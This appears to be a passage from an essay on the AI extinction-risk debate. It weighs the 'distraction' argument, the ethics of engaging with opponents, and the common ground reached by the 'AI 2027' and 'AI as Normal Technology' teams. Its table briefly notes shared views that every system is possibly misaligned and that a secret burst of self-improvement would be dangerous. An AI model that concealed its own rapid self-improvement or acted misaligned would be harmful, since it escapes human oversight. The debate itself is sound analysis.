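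### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by asking why we shouldn't care about both. Critics still make the complaint. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that "AI is already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation.

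Swoboda and colleagues turn the complaint into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that if it does, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would be a distraction.

| Supposed effect | Has it happened? | Did talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
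|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can go to both problems |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; many academics and others also take part | More likely their existing wealth and power | It could, but companies in other industries do the same |
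| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Little evidence | Doubtful; whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from raising risks | Somewhat, if companies played down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Doubtful; California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | The veto suggests not | In principle |

They reject the second premise because attention isn't always a fixed quantity, but they concede that some distraction could occur. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to prevent it. They find the argument "largely unsupported".

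This seems roughly right, but the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Much of it is single examples, and some of these are out of date. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on catastrophic risk, so the fourth effect is now easier to believe. More importantly, Swoboda and colleagues point out that interest in present harms has held steady or grown. Critics can reply that it would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

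Experiments can test that reply, at least for public opinion. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms.

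This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which one worry pushes another out of a person's head. Its two main limits are that participants read a few headlines rather than years of news coverage, and that they only had to report their worries. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee with ten days for hearings has to take a day from one subject to give it to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments therefore don't refute critics who worry about those.

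Even so, distraction is a poor reason for rejecting the AI risk argument. Suppose a head teacher won't listen to a report of asbestos in the school because it would distract staff from dealing with bullying. Bullying is a real problem, but whether the report is a distraction depends on whether there is asbestos. Likewise, the risk of extinction is a distraction only if it is small or nobody can reduce it, and a critic can't know either without examining the argument or relying on someone who has. The complaint is also about public attention, and a critic who reads "The Problem" privately takes none of that away from Robert Williams.

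Catastrophic and other AI harms may not be separate subjects. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp line between them. A rule requiring companies to test their systems and report failures could help with both.

### Whether one side's refusal releases the other

A proponent who hears the podcast might decide that he owes Bender and Hanna nothing. As far as fairness between the two sides goes, he is largely right, because a critic who announces that she will mock whatever you write can't complain if you don't write to her. He might also decline a public debate until she answers in writing, hoping to encourage her to do so.

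Fairness is only one reason to read an opponent. Suppose two doctors who share a patient have fallen out, and one refuses to read the other's notes. The second doctor should still read hers, for the patient's sake, because they may contain something he missed. A proponent who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has the same reason to consider a good objection, whether or not the objector is polite. If he advises a government, he also owes this to the people his advice affects. The same is true of a critic whom proponents have ignored.

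Refusing to read doesn't work as a punishment either. If a proponent privately ignores *The AI Con*, its authors will never know, so he can't change their behaviour and only loses whatever he would have learned from the book.

A critic who refuses to engage with replies can make her own work less worth reading. She will probably repeat mistakes that someone has already corrected, so she may have less new to say. A proponent then has reason to read her less and to start with critics who do respond, such as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, but her refusal doesn't justify concluding that there are no good objections.

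### A symmetry test

People find it easy to excuse their own side. One way to check for this is to state your reason for ignoring the other side without naming anyone, then ask whether you would accept the same reason from them for ignoring you.

"They have a stake in the answer" is a poor reason to ignore the other side. AI researchers have careers to protect, safety organisations have donors to persuade, and authors on both sides have books to sell, yet hardly anyone thinks their own stake entitles others to ignore them. "Their subject distracts from a more important one" is no better a reason. A proponent of AI risk arguments could use it to ignore every wrongful arrest in Detroit, and Bender and Hanna would be right to object.

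Bender has objected to dismissal on grounds like this. When the head of an AI company described resistance to AI as "denialism", she replied that the label was an attempt to dismiss critics "out of hand" as frightened or under-informed. Her complaint was fair. But in the podcast episode, she and Hanna say that "AI 2027" was written by "TESCREALists" and that nobody should be surprised by what they write. That label comes from an acronym for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism, and it also lets a listener dismiss a text because of who wrote it.

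Anyone should accept some other reasons from an opponent, such as "I have read a leading version of the argument, and this step fails" or "I have no time to look into it, and no opinion".

Bender and Hanna could say that the two sides aren't in the same position, because AI enthusiasts and some of the doomsayers have a great deal of money, which buys the attention of policymakers. That difference is relevant to deciding whom to mock or who should get a seat at a hearing, but not to whether an argument is sound.

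The test doesn't require people to treat every opponent alike. An astronomer ignores astrologers because their predictions have repeatedly failed. That reason passes the test because she would give up her own theories if they had failed as badly. A reason can also pass the test and still be bad, as when two people are too lazy to read each other's arguments and agree that either may dismiss the other without doing so.

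### Two teams that did talk

In April 2025, the month "AI 2027" appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Members of the two teams debated each other, and the "AI 2027" team thanked its opponents for the effort they put into engaging.

In July 2025 three of the people involved spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. One of them, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, then drafted a joint text, which members of both teams revised until it represented their views. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) list eleven points of agreement. Several depend on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that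 can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people.

| Subject | What both teams accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI, which probably won't arrive before 2029 | Whether it will probably arrive within a decade |
| Benchmarks | AI may soon beat experts on most existing tests | How much the scores reveal about real work |
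| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would be enough for strong AGI |
| Self-improvement | A secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research could cause one |

In the text, the two teams agree more about policy than about the future. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and neither wants current AI to have autonomous control of critical systems. A legislator could act on all of these points without deciding which team is right.

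The main dispute remained. The three members of the "AI 2027" team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The "AI 2027" team had moved their dates back by two to four years since April, but they attributed this to events and a better forecasting model, not to their opponents' arguments. The exchange did clarify why the two teams disagree. The "AI 2027" team thinks AI will speed up its own development once it can do AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think slow feedback from the real world will hold it back. The two teams said they were working on measurements that could show which is happening.

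These were unusually willing opponents. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another, and that the two essays have no easy middle ground. It would be harder still to get Bender and Hanna to sign a text with people they have called fringe. Yet, as Mulvihill describes it, *The AI Con* calls for transparency, firm rules against unacceptable uses of AI, and a requirement that companies prove their products aren't harmful. The three members of the "AI 2027" team want developers to publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe, so the two groups could probably draft at least one clause of a law together.
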